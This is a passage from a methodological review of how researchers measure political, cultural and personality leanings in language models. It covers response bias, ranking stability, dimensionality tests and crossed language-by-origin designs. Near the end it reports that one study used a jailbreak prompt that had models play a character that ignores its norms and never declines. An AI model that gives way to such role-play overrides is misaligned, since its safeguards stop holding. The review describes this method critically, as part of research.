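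The "signal" in the ratio needs even more care because it measures the spread between the models in the study, not differences between human cultures. If Nguyen and Ahmad had tested 12 models with very similar views, every ratio would have gone up without any model becoming less stable. An unstable model can also have a low ratio. On the question about homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first one under 25 of the 29 other prompts, but its ratio was only 0.57 because the models were far apart on that question.

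Rewording a survey question also changed how noisy it was. In an earlier run, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of using the survey's wording, "How important is God in your life?" The reworded question was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the original wording, the median fell to 0.95 and the abortion question became the noisiest.

Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries, but it moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. The Western lean found by earlier studies still appeared despite these shifts. The ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place had an average position of (2.97, 0.59), 0.39 units from the average that Tao and colleagues had reported for GPT models. One reason is that the friendly and combative tones both pushed models further towards self-expression on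 average, so they could not cancel the lean. All the prompts were in English, so these results don't show whether the lean would appear in other languages.

### Separating a trait from a response bias

Averaging over many prompts reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a consistent tendency, such as picking high numbers whatever the question. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 instruction-tuned models for this kind of response bias. Ten were proprietary, including GPT-5.4 and Claude models, and 46 were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The tests used five personality scales and 24 measures of risk-taking.

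The method relies on questions that measure the same trait in opposite directions. On a neuroticism scale, for example, agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates more neuroticism (a forward-keyed item), while agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates less (a reverse-keyed item). An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, but a respondent who tends to choose the high end of the answer scale will agree with both.

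Meyer and colleagues write the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. The keying $k_j$ is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items. If there are enough items for the random error to average out, the respondent's mean answers to the forward items ($F_i$) and the reverse items ($R_i$) are

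$$F_i = \theta_i + b_i, \qquad R_i = 2m - \theta_i + b_i$$

The trait raises one mean and lowers the other, while the bias raises both. The next step is to ask how the two means vary together across respondents. The constant $2m$ drops out of a covariance, which leaves

$$\text{Cov}(F,R) = \text{Cov}(\theta + b,\; b - \theta) = \text{Var}(b) - \text{Var}(\theta)$$

because the two cross terms, $\text{Cov}(\theta,b)$ and $-\text{Cov}(b,\theta)$, cancel. So a positive covariance means that respondents differ more in bias than in the trait, and a negative one means the reverse.

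The same equations give estimates for each respondent. Half the difference between the two means, added to the midpoint, estimates the trait. Half their sum, minus the midpoint, estimates the bias. Here are two invented models on a five-point neuroticism scale with a midpoint of 3:

| | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4 | (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = +0.8 |
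| Model E | 2.6 | 1.8 | 3 + (2.6 − 1.8)/2 = 3.4 | (2.6 + 1.8)/2 − 3 = −0.8 |

The two models are equally neurotic, to the extent that the word applies to models, but a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would give them scores 1.6 points apart.

Among 20,993 people who took the same personality test, the correlation between forward and reverse means ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits, as expected if people differ mainly in personality. Among the models, it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. If trait and bias are independent, bias accounts for $(1 + \rho)/2$ of the variance, where $\rho$ is the correlation. That gives 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. Five models gave the same number to every item, but excluding them only lowers the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74, which still implies that bias accounts for roughly 78–87% of the variance.

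Some models were biased towards the high end and others towards the low end. Across the instruments that allowed the comparison, the average bias of proprietary models was about half that of open-weight models (0.23 against 0.48), though still well above the average person's 0.09. Most of the models tested were open-weight, so the headline percentages probably overstate the problem for the chatbots that most people use.

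The study also shows why a standard check on questionnaires can mislead. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which is high when respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. The models' alphas were 0.85 to 0.96, normally considered good to excellent, on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, but fell to around zero or below on balanced instruments. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the consistency of answers was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people.

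The 81–90% figure is a share of the differences between models, not of any one model's answer. If developers have trained all their models to be about equally calm and agreeable, the models will differ little in those traits, and even a modest bias will account for most of the remaining differences. A trait that every model shares has no effect on the calculation, since adding the same amount to every model's $\theta$ leaves the variance unchanged. This matters a lot for politics, where the most repeated finding is a lean that nearly all models share.

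### Applying the test to political and value questions

Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and risk, and say the question remains open for other domains. The closest political evidence concerns acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that this effect is around 10% in people. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, agreement counts as right-wing on 36 of the Political Compass statements and as left-wing on 20. A mildly agreeable respondent would therefore score about 0.26 points to the right on the paper's normalised scale.

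That imbalance means a habit of agreeing can't explain the models' left-wing scores. If anything, it would hide part of a left-wing lean. A habit of disagreeing would push scores to the left, but almost every model would need that habit for it to explain why almost every model lands in the left-libertarian quadrant, and Meyer and colleagues found biases in both directions. Response bias is thus a more plausible explanation for the gaps between models than for their shared lean. This argument assumes that a model's bias on political statements resembles its bias on personality items, which nobody seems to have checked.

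An early experiment came close to directly testing whether response bias affects the scores. Jochen Hartmann and colleagues (2023), as described in a review by Röttger and colleagues, gave GPT-3.5 a version of the Political Compass with the statements negated. The model still scored in the left-libertarian quadrant but looked substantially more centrist. This is roughly what we would expect if response bias had exaggerated a real lean in the original score. However, the experiment tested only one old model, and language models sometimes handle negation badly.

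*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) has a better design for this purpose. It compares eight models with Swiss parties on two sets of questions, one from the voting-advice website Smartvote and one from national referendums. On the Smartvote questions, most of the models agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. For the referendums, the study tests whether a model tends to say yes or no overall, then separates the votes by political direction. This helps distinguish a model that favours "yes" whatever the proposal's direction from a progressive model, which should say yes to progressive proposals and no to conservative ones.

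The cultural map allows a similar rough check because its items are scored in different directions. For happiness, trust and signing petitions, the answer that counts towards self-expression comes first or has the lowest number. For homosexuality, it has the highest number, 10. A model that consistently picked the first option or low numbers would look self-expressive on three of these items and the opposite on the fourth. In Nguyen and Ahmad's data, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered 10 on homosexuality every time, so at least that part of their Western lean is hard to attribute to a tendency to pick one end of the scale.

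Recent work on a related problem suggests that researchers still make mistakes with item keying and that newer models don't necessarily give better results. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) asked 47 language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to answer a workplace survey as particular Lithuanian employees would. Thirteen of the 68 items were reverse-keyed, and correcting an earlier study's scoring of those items changed the ranking of the models. In five of ten product lines, the newest release imitated the employees worse than an earlier release had, by more than sampling error could explain, and in none was it clearly better. The study concerns how well models imitate people, not which positions they express by default, but it is a reason not to assume that problems found in 2024 have gone away.

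### Rankings that survive a change of conditions

A researcher who only wants to compare models may not need exact scores. If changing the questions raises every model's score by the same amount, the models' order stays the same. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) defends value questionnaires on these grounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated its 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable courses of action, and three experts screened them. The team gave the scenarios to 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several Russian models. The scenarios cover seven topics and four roles, in which the model advises a person, acts as their agent, chooses on their behalf or judges someone else's behaviour. A score is the share of choices that are emancipative rather than obedient on one axis, or secular rather than sacred on the other.

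The researchers ranked the models separately under each condition and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W. A W of 1 means the rankings are identical. Unrelated rankings have an average W of one divided by the number of rankings, so rows of this table can be compared only after allowing for this chance level.

| What changed | Rankings compared | W expected by chance | W, emancipative axis | W, secular axis |
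|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Topic | 7 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Language (English or Russian) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Every value is well above chance, even though the scores varied a lot with the model's role and the topic. Averaged over all models, the share of emancipative or secular choices was 57% when the model acted as an agent and 80% when it judged someone else's behaviour. It was 55% for scientific topics and 76% for family ones. A score from this instrument therefore means little unless the reader knows which roles and topics it covers.

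Some of these results only weakly support the claim that the models keep their rank order. A W of 0.51 across four roles corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.35, though even perfectly stable models would have reached only about 0.56 because each role has its own scenarios. The order holds mainly at the ends of the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, while T-Lite, a Russian model, ranged from 4th to 19th on the emancipative axis and GPT-OSS-120B from 4th to 18th on the secular axis.

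The models' ranks could also be stable because some models consistently favor the first or second option, regardless of content. Didenko and colleagues always showed the two options in the same order. They could tell from the wording which option held the scored pole in 141 items, and in 129 of these (91%) it was the second. Suppose two models have identical values, but one picks the second option 10 percentage points more often regardless of content. On these items it gains 10 points where the scored pole comes second and loses 10 where it comes first, so its score is about 8 points higher. This gap would appear in every role, on every topic, in both languages and at both temperatures, because none of those changes swaps the options.

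Slot preferences could explain the full range of the models' overall scores, from 55% to 84%, only if they differed by about 35 percentage points between models. That seems a lot for current models, although Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 picked the same slot up to 92% of the time. Much smaller differences would be enough to reorder the models in the middle of the ranking. Slot preference alone can't explain why scores change by over 20 points between roles, so the models are clearly responding to what the scenarios say, but a slot preference could still raise a model's score.

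The researchers did run a pilot with the options in both orders and found no substantial effect. They no longer have records of which models and how many items it covered, so the smallest effect it could have detected is unknown. They plan to repeat the test. This need not require more runs, because at temperature zero most models gave the same answer in nearly all of the 30 runs, and half of those could have used the opposite order. The main experiment also used a single prompt template. GYROval therefore does not really contradict the earlier studies, because it did not vary the prompt wording or the arrangement of the options, which had caused the most trouble in those studies.

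### Why the model can still explain most of the variance

Sakhawat and colleagues found that the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance in political test scores, which seems hard to reconcile with the findings above. The discrepancy arises partly because their figure applies to whole tests, while the noise-to-signal ratio applies to single questions.

A simplified calculation shows how much more repeatable an average score can be than a single answer. Suppose that on a typical item, the noise and the real differences between models each have a variance of 1, so model identity accounts for half of the total variance. Suppose too that a quarter of the real variance comes from a general lean that affects every item on the axis, while the rest is specific to each item. Now average over the 43 items on the compass's social axis, treating them as equally weighted and the noise as independent.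 The general part stays at 0.25, while the specific part shrinks to 0.75/43, or about 0.017, and the noise to 1/43, or about 0.023. Model identity now accounts for 0.267 of a total variance of 0.290, or 92%.

With the 18 items on the economic axis, the same calculation gives 84%. Each answer also affects the economic score more. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructed the compass's hidden weights and found that switching between the two extreme answers moves the score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic item and 0.47 for a social one. Three complete reversals on economic items would therefore shift a model's score by more than three points. Noise from wording may also be correlated across items, because a phrase that makes a model more agreeable can affect many answers at once. This is probably why Röttger and colleagues got such large shifts from such small edits.

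The same paper separates two sources of variation with the law of total variance. For a score $S$ and a prompt $p$,

$$\text{Var}(S) = \mathbb{E}_p[\text{Var}(S \mid p)] + \text{Var}_p(\mathbb{E}[S \mid p])$$

The first term is the average variation in the answers when the prompt stays the same. The second is the variation in the expected score from one prompt to another. Running a questionnaire ten times with one prompt, as several of the older studies did, gives information only about the first term. The scores may vary very little across those runs even if wording has a large effect.

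The main explanation is that "which model was answering" covers anything stable about a model. If one model habitually picks strong answers, or answers "no" more often than another, an analysis of variance counts that habit as a difference between models, just as it does a political lean. The 90% could in principle consist mostly of response bias, in which case the results of Sakhawat and colleagues and of Meyer and colleagues would both be correct. Response bias probably doesn't fully explain the differences on the economic axis, where three differently built questionnaires rank models in much the same way. It remains a serious possibility for gaps between models that appear on only one questionnaire.

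The percentage also depends on which changes a researcher tries, and Sakhawat and colleagues' ten phrasings were a mild test. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* gave 8Values to seven models under prompts with an explicit ideology. For GPT-5, Grok, Qwen and Kimi, each model's average positions under four of those prompts enclosed 31–39% of a plane with one economic axis and one liberty–authority axis. If an analysis included prompts like these, model identity would explain far less than 90%.

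## Tests of whether there is one dimension or several

The choice of model explains most of the variance in quiz scores, so models differ in some stable way. They could differ along one dimension, from more to less left-wing, or along several largely unrelated dimensions. Two large studies tested this and concluded that one dimension is not enough, but their figures support that conclusion less clearly than their summaries suggest.

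### Several traits and several questionnaires

A stable score may not measure the trait named on the axis. To check, psychologists give the same respondents several questionnaires that each cover several traits, then correlate every score with every other in a multitrait–multimethod matrix. Two tests of the same trait should agree, and more closely than tests of different traits do. If scores for two traits within one questionnaire correlate just as strongly, both may reflect a general lean, or a habit of answering that affects the whole questionnaire.

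Sakhawat and colleagues built such a matrix from the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8Values. As mentioned earlier, economic scores correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 across quizzes, while the Compass's social score correlated at 0.72 with progressivism but only 0.03 with authority. On average, correlations were 0.82 for the same trait on different quizzes, 0.34 for different traits on the same quiz, and 0.18 for different traits on different quizzes. This pattern looks like strong evidence for several dimensions.

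However, these correlations appear to come from seven models, not the 26 in the main sample. The published p-value for a correlation of 0.92 is about 5 × 10⁻²⁸, but 26 models would give about 10⁻¹¹. A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong by chance if the two scores were unrelated, and for a given correlation it shrinks as the number of independent observations grows. The published value fits 70 observations, which is how many the study's phrasing experiment produced when seven models took each quiz once under each of ten phrasings.

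Ten runs of the same model, such as GPT-4o mini, are not ten independent observations. If the same correlations came from seven independent observations, one per model, the p-value would be about 0.003 for 0.92 and about 0.07 for 0.72, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Grok 4.1 Fast also has an outsized influence on the correlations. It scored +3.0 on the Compass's economic axis, while the other six models scored between −2.5 and −6.3, so it accounts for 73% of the variance in the models' average scores. Any quiz that also put Grok well to the right would correlate strongly with the Compass, almost regardless of how it ordered the other six.

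A similar problem affects the study's finding that closed models are more culturally progressive than open-weight ones. The test counted 110 runs in each group and gave a t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of 12.5. Using one average for each of the 26 models reduces the t-statistic to about 2.7. The difference may well be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it looks.

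### The same comparison with 26 models

Sakhawat and colleagues published each model's average scores, so one can calculate the correlations across all 26 models. In this table, a positive number means that left scores tend to go with left scores, libertarian with libertarian, or left and progressive with libertarian.

| Scores compared | All 26 models | Without Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic: Compass and 8Values | 0.71 | 0.60 |
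| Economic: Compass and SapplyValues | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Economic: 8Values and SapplyValues | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Liberty: Compass and 8Values | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Liberty: Compass and SapplyValues | 0.05 | −0.19 |
| Liberty: 8Values and SapplyValues | 0.08 | −0.39 |
| Economic and liberty, within the Compass | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Economic and liberty, within 8Values | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Liberty and progress, within 8Values | 0.86 | 0.89 |

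The economic scores still agree, but only moderately. The bigger change concerns authority. Sakhawat and colleagues inferred that the Compass's social axis measures cultural values instead of authority, because it did not match SapplyValues' authority scale. But the social axis matches the liberty scale of 8Values well, and SapplyValues' authority scale matches neither, so SapplyValues is the outlier, at least when language models take the quizzes. The Compass's social axis does also track progressivism (0.64 with the SapplyValues measure across the 26 models), but so does the liberty scale of 8Values. Neither quiz separates authority from progressivism well.

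Random error is unlikely to explain why SapplyValues disagrees. When each of the 26 models took the quizzes ten times, the choice of model explained 88% of the variance in the SapplyValues authority score and 89–96% on the other axes. In the phrasing experiment it explained 73% of the variance in that score, the lowest figure for any axis. (Each model took each version only once, so a phrasing that moved one model left and another right would count as noise.) Random error weakens a correlation roughly as follows:

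$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{rel}_x \cdot \text{rel}_y}$$

Here rel is the reliability of each score, roughly approximated by the share of variance due to the model. With reliabilities of 0.73 and 0.95, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as about 0.58, not 0.05. The SapplyValues scale seems to measure something stable about the models, but it isn't clear what.

The last column contains the best evidence in this study for one dominant dimension. Among the 25 models other than Grok 4, those further left on economics are usually also more libertarian, and the two Compass axes have a correlation of 0.84. Grok 4 is an exception, close to the center on economics (−0.4) but strongly libertarian (−5.8). Grok 4.1 Fast departs further from the pattern in the same direction and is the only one of the 33 models across both experiments in the right-libertarian quadrant.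 The apparent difference between the economic and social axes therefore depends heavily on whether the sample includes xAI models.

This correlation could also arise because some models choose "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" more often than others. Nearly all the models are left-libertarian, so the ones that do this would tend to score further out on both axes. Meyer and colleagues found that response habits of this general kind account for most of the differences between models on personality scales. Comparing how often each model picks the strong options would show whether the same is true here.

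Sakhawat and colleagues make a separate argument from clustering. They used k-means, an algorithm that assigns each model to the group with the nearest average, to sort the models into two groups. They then measured how well the groups separated. If $a$ is a model's average distance from the other members of its own group and $b$ is its average distance from the nearest other group, its silhouette score is

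$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A silhouette score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. The average was 0.343 on the Compass's two axes and 0.422 on the four axes of 8Values, which the researchers interpret as a sign that more dimensions capture more structure. The gain is modest, and it reverses when there are more than two groups. With three groups, the Compass scored 0.459 and 8Values 0.424, and the Compass also scored higher for every larger number of groups up to nine. The silhouette score doesn't measure the number of dimensions, because models could form two tight groups on a single line or spread evenly through four dimensions without forming groups.

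### Models beside legislators, judges and voters

In April and May 2026, Aldahoul and colleagues tested 43 models with methods that political scientists use to estimate dimensions from votes. They told the models to vote as members of Congress on 1,221 bills from 2007 onwards, decide 1,749 cases as Supreme Court justices, and answer 46 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study as voters. They then scaled the models' answers together with those of 1,327 legislators, 16 justices and 60,000 survey respondents.

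The analysis of Congress used W-NOMINATE, which gives each legislator a point on a map and each bill two points, one for passing and one for failing. A legislator is more likely to vote for the nearer outcome. The software estimates the positions that make the recorded votes most probable. The first dimension mostly separates the parties, and the second captures patterns that the first does not explain. On the first dimension, the language models spread across nearly the whole gap between Democrats and Republicans.

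The second dimension is harder to interpret. Aldahoul and colleagues think it measures views on civil rights and social justice, and conclude that the models are liberal on it. But they also describe its positive end as conservative and place most models well above the Republicans, which would make the models very conservative. Because the dimension separates the models from both parties, it might also have little to do with civil rights. The models voted on short descriptions, without pressure from party leaders or constituents, and any voting patterns they shared as a result could set them apart from real legislators.

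Some models' positions are also doubtful. Llama 3.2 1B was among the most liberal models on the first dimension, but Llama 3.2 was among the most Republican-leaning in a simpler analysis of how often models vote with each party on bills from the 118th Congress. When the researchers changed the order of the options on those bills, Llama 3.2 1B's answers agreed with one another no better than chance.

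The Supreme Court analysis has only one dimension, so it can't show whether a second is needed. It placed every model to the left of Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kennedy. Every model was also on the Democratic side of the voter scale. The voter dimension explains 32% of the variation, whereas each component would explain only about 2% if the 46 questions were unrelated. But a strong first component doesn't rule out others, and this one mostly describes differences among voters rather than models.

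The order of the models is a better clue. Phi 3.5 MoE was one of the most liberal models on the congressional scale and one of the most conservative on the voter scale, while GLM 5 Turbo showed the opposite pattern. A single lean that shows up in every role wouldn't easily explain this, but the result doesn't establish several repeatable tendencies either, because the roles and questions changed together. GLM 5 Turbo is also a poor example because it rarely gave usable answers when the researchers reworded the voter prompt.

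### Positions issue by issue

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that models look moderate overall only because their strongly partisan positions on different issues offset each other. They tested this by scoring 39 models separately on each of the eight issues in the 2022 survey, again with the average strong Democrat at 0 and the average strong Republican at 1. The table shows how many models scored beyond each benchmark.

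| Issue | Median voter's score | Models left of strong Democrats | Models right of median voter | Models right of strong Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | 0.25 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthcare | 0.39 | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| Climate | 0.14 | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | 17 | 17 | 3 |
| Policing | 0.43 | 16 | 11 | 3 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | 4 | 20 | 5 |
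| Immigration | 0.44 | 2 | 16 | 1 |
| **Total, of 312 positions** | | **168** | **69** | **12** |

Most models are better described as left-leaning to very different degrees than as balanced. More than half of the positions are to the left of the average strong Democrat, and about 4% are to the right of the average strong Republican (the researchers report about 3%). If strong positions offset each other in most models, these two shares would be much closer. Ten of the 39 models do have strong positions on both sides, with at least one beyond each party's benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 1.05 on gun control and −0.24 on government spending.

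The leftward positions may also be less extreme than they sound. On healthcare, 32 of the 39 models have the same score, −0.21, which is probably the score for giving the liberal answer to all four questions. A group's average can't reach the end of the scale unless every member gives those answers, so many individual strong Democrats would also score to the left of their group's average.

The differences between issues are still large. Almost every model is left of strong Democrats on spending, but on gun control 20 models are to the right of the median voter, 10 are to the left and 9 are level. A single label would miss this difference, but the difference could also arise if all the models had a similar lean and gave more conservative answers on gun control. To find out whether models have several separate tendencies, we need to know whether the ones that are more conservative on one issue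 are also more conservative on others.

In the published scores for 39 models, positions on immigration and abortion correlate at 0.57, but policing correlates at −0.19 with immigration and −0.27 with abortion. The two negative figures depend partly on GLM 5 Turbo and Qwen 3.5 35B, which have unusually extreme scores. Without them, the three correlations are 0.52, −0.05 and −0.11. If a single lean explained all three positions, the correlations should all be clearly positive. This pattern is probably the study's best evidence for more than one tendency, with policing separate from at least some of the other social issues. Mistral Large, for example, scores −0.46 on immigration and 0.84 on policing.

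These scores rest on few questions, though, and random error pulls correlations towards zero. Only four questions cover immigration, and most models score 0.00, 0.50 or 0.94, so one different answer seems to move a model by about half the distance between the parties. Aldahoul and colleagues found that some answers changed when they reworded the voter prompt. They measured agreement with the original answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when the answers are identical and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Kappa averaged about 0.77 for the 33 models that took a side on at least half the questions under every prompt. If "support" and "oppose" are equally common, that means about 12% of answers changed.

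A model's profile should also hold when the questions change. The researchers ran the 2024 edition of the survey too, and some positions carried over better than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.99 on a combined measure of gun control and policing, close to its earlier 1.05 on gun control. On abortion it went from 0.70, near the Republican end, to −0.21, left of strong Democrats. The two surveys ask different questions, so the model could really hold different positions on different abortion policies, but "conservative on abortion" is not a safe description of it.

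### Why the variance of the answers cannot settle it

The variance that Aldahoul and colleagues use to measure inconsistency can't reveal structure by topic, because with answers coded +1 and −1 it only restates the average. For $n$ answers $x_i$ with mean $m$,

$$\text{Var}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^2 - m^2 = 1 - m^2$$

because the square of either code is 1. If $p$ is the share of conservative answers, then $m = 2p - 1$ and the variance is $4p(1-p)$. It depends only on how many answers are conservative, not on which ones. The median voter's variance of 0.79 simply means that about 73% of that person's answers are on one side.

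This undermines the finding that models are about as consistent as strong partisans, which means only that they lean about as far to one side. The same applies to an exploratory result that instruction-tuned models are more consistent than base models, since the tuned models also lean further left. For the congressional votes, the researchers describe the models as split about 50/50 between the two parties' positions on bills and cases, with median variances of 0.66 for bills and 0.99 for cases. That description roughly fits the cases, where the formula gives a split of about 55/45, but not the bills, where it gives about 79/21.

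Their second measure of inconsistency has the same weakness. It comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a respondent's position from the pattern of answers while allowing some questions to be more informative than others. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a respondent at position $\theta$ gives the conservative answer to question $j$ is

$$P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}$$

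where $b_j$ is the position at which both answers are equally likely and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates people on either side of that point. The researchers used the precision of the estimate of $\theta$ as their measure, on the view that more precise means more inconsistent. But for respondents who answer all the same questions, precision depends on $\theta$ itself. It is highest where the questions are most informative, which in this survey is near the middle. So this measure, too, mostly describes how far a respondent is from the center.

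Splitting the variance by topic would help. If topic $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of the questions and a model's average answer on it is $m_k$, then

$$1 - m^2 = \sum_k w_k(1 - m_k^2) + \sum_k w_k(m_k - m)^2$$

The first sum measures how mixed the answers are within topics, and the second measures how much the topics differ. Two hypothetical models, F and G, each answer eight questions on each of four topics and give eight conservative answers in total. F gives all eight on policing, while G gives two on each topic. Both have a variance of 0.75, but all of F's variance lies between topics and all of G's lies within them. Some variance between topics will appear by chance. In this example, it would be about 0.07 if the eight conservative answers fell at random. A real test would have to compare a model's between-topic variance with that baseline.

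### Avoidance and engagement

All these methods need a model to take a side. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) measures separately whether a model does so. The researchers wrote 105 statements about American economic and social policy and let the models reply freely. Another language model, Mistral Small, sorted each reply into one of four levels of agreement or a fifth category, "prefer not to answer". Replies from the original ChatGPT 3.5 fell into the fifth category 92.55% of the time, and those from the original Llama 3.2 1B did so 55.02% of the time. The researchers also trained a liberal and a conservative version of each model, which avoided answering in 0.4% to 12.6% of cases.

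The analysis has two stages. The first uses the two-parameter formula above to model the probability that a reply avoids a statement, instead of the probability that it is conservative. The second uses a related formula for ordered answers to estimate where each model falls between left and right, based only on replies that express a position. Both original models landed between their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models avoid politics more than they take sides, and that earlier studies exaggerated their bias.

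The avoidance finding is useful, although both models are old and the study is a pilot. It also shows how much format matters. When Aldahoul and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a one-word answer, it took a side on about 98% of the survey questions, even when they addressed it as a language model. Avoidance hasn't disappeared in newer models. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave almost no usable answers when the same researchers reworded the voter prompt, though some of the unusable answers could be formatting failures.

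The claim that the models are balanced is much weaker. A model isn't neutral just because it scores between a version trained to be liberal and one trained to be conservative, since the whole range of ordinary models might fall between those two. ChatGPT's position is also based on the 7% of replies that took a side, and these may not resemble what it would have said about the other statements. The 630 "respondents" behind each statement are repeated runs of only six models, the same problem as in the quiz correlations.

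The study can't establish how many ideological dimensions there are. Its second stage places each model on one left–right scale, and four of the six models had been trained to be liberal or conservative on economic and social questions together. A single scale would fit those models well even if the two sets of views were unrelated in ordinary models. The study does support keeping willingness to take a position separate from the position itself, because a model that rarely answers and one that gives centrist answers could get the same average score.

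Peng and colleagues make a similar distinction in their study of 43 models released between April 2023 and September 2024. They divided survey questions on nine American topics into two groups. For the highly polarized topics (presidential elections, immigration, abortion, and which party handles issues better), they measured how far and how consistently a model leaned towards either party. For the less polarized topics (foreign policy, discrimination, climate change, misinformation, and the country's most important problem), they measured engagement, such as how much concern a model expressed or how accurate it was about misinformation.

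Most of the models leaned left or center-left on the first group. They varied more in how they engaged with the second group, where the researchers identified four clusters. Neither size nor whether a model was open-source strongly predicted its behavior. These results suggest that models can share a partisan lean and still differ in ways a left–right score would miss. However, the researchers chose the two groups of topics in advance, so the study doesn't test whether models' answers naturally divide that way. Climate change also fits poorly in the less polarized group, because it sharply divides American parties.

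When models refused a question, Peng and colleagues used a jailbreak prompt that told the model to play a character that ignores its usual norms and never declines. This filled gaps in the data, but refusals are also evidence of a model's willingness to engage, and the character's opinions may differ from those the model would otherwise express.

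## Experiments that vary the prompt language and the developer's country

Most of the results so far come from questions in English. A model's answers might be less critical of the Chinese government in Chinese than in English, and a Chinese company's model might answer differently from an American company's in either language. Comparing an American model in English with a Chinese model in Chinese can't separate these two possibilities, because both the language and the developer change.

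A crossed design separates the effect of the prompt language from that of the developer's country by giving every model the same questions in every language. In this example, invented scores from 0 to 100 show how favourably each model writes about the Chinese government.

| | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| American model | 30 | 45 |
| Chinese model | 40 | 75 |

The language effect is the change when the same model switches from English to Chinese. It is 15 points for the American model and 35 for the Chinese one, or 25 on average. The origin effect is the gap between the two models in the same language. It is 10 points in English and 30 in Chinese, or 20 on average. The interaction is how much the effect of one factor depends on the other. Here it is 20 points, whether calculated from the language effects (35 − 15) or the origin effects (30 − 10). Someone who tested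 each model only in its home language would find a 45-point gap but could not tell that 25 of those points came from the language.

### Writing about the United States and China

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, applied this design to two American models (GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3). They grouped 13,374 news articles by topic and picked 60 issues, 30 about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. They inserted each issue into 100 templates based on real requests for writing help, such as for a letter to one's boss or a report outline. Using three framings and two languages produced 36,000 prompts. The published results appear to use only one framing, or 12,000 responses per model.

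Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each response as a refusal or as one of five stances, from entirely positive to entirely negative. The researchers checked it against 500 hand-labelled responses and found it about equally accurate in the two languages. The table below shows the percentage of positive responses minus the percentage of negative ones, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
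|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen-3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

On China-related issues, the prompt language affects the score about twice as much as the developer's country. Switching the prompt to Chinese raises the score by an average of 34 points, while switching from an American to a Chinese model raises it by 17. The effect of language is larger for the Chinese models (42 points) than for the American ones (26 points).

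On US-related issues, Chinese models score 21 points lower on average. The average effect of language is close to zero because Chinese prompts make the Chinese models more negative and the American models more positive. These results don't fit the paper's summary that English prompts favour the United States and Chinese prompts disfavour it.

The list of issues may explain part of this. The "US-related" issues include panda diplomacy, a summit between China, Japan and South Korea, and closer ties between China and Russia, but a positive text about panda diplomacy, for example, isn't pro-American. All three were among the five US-related issues where the prompt language affected GPT-4o-mini most.

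Lim and Röttger measured the two effects with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions of stances, $P$ and $Q$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}, \qquad H(P) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

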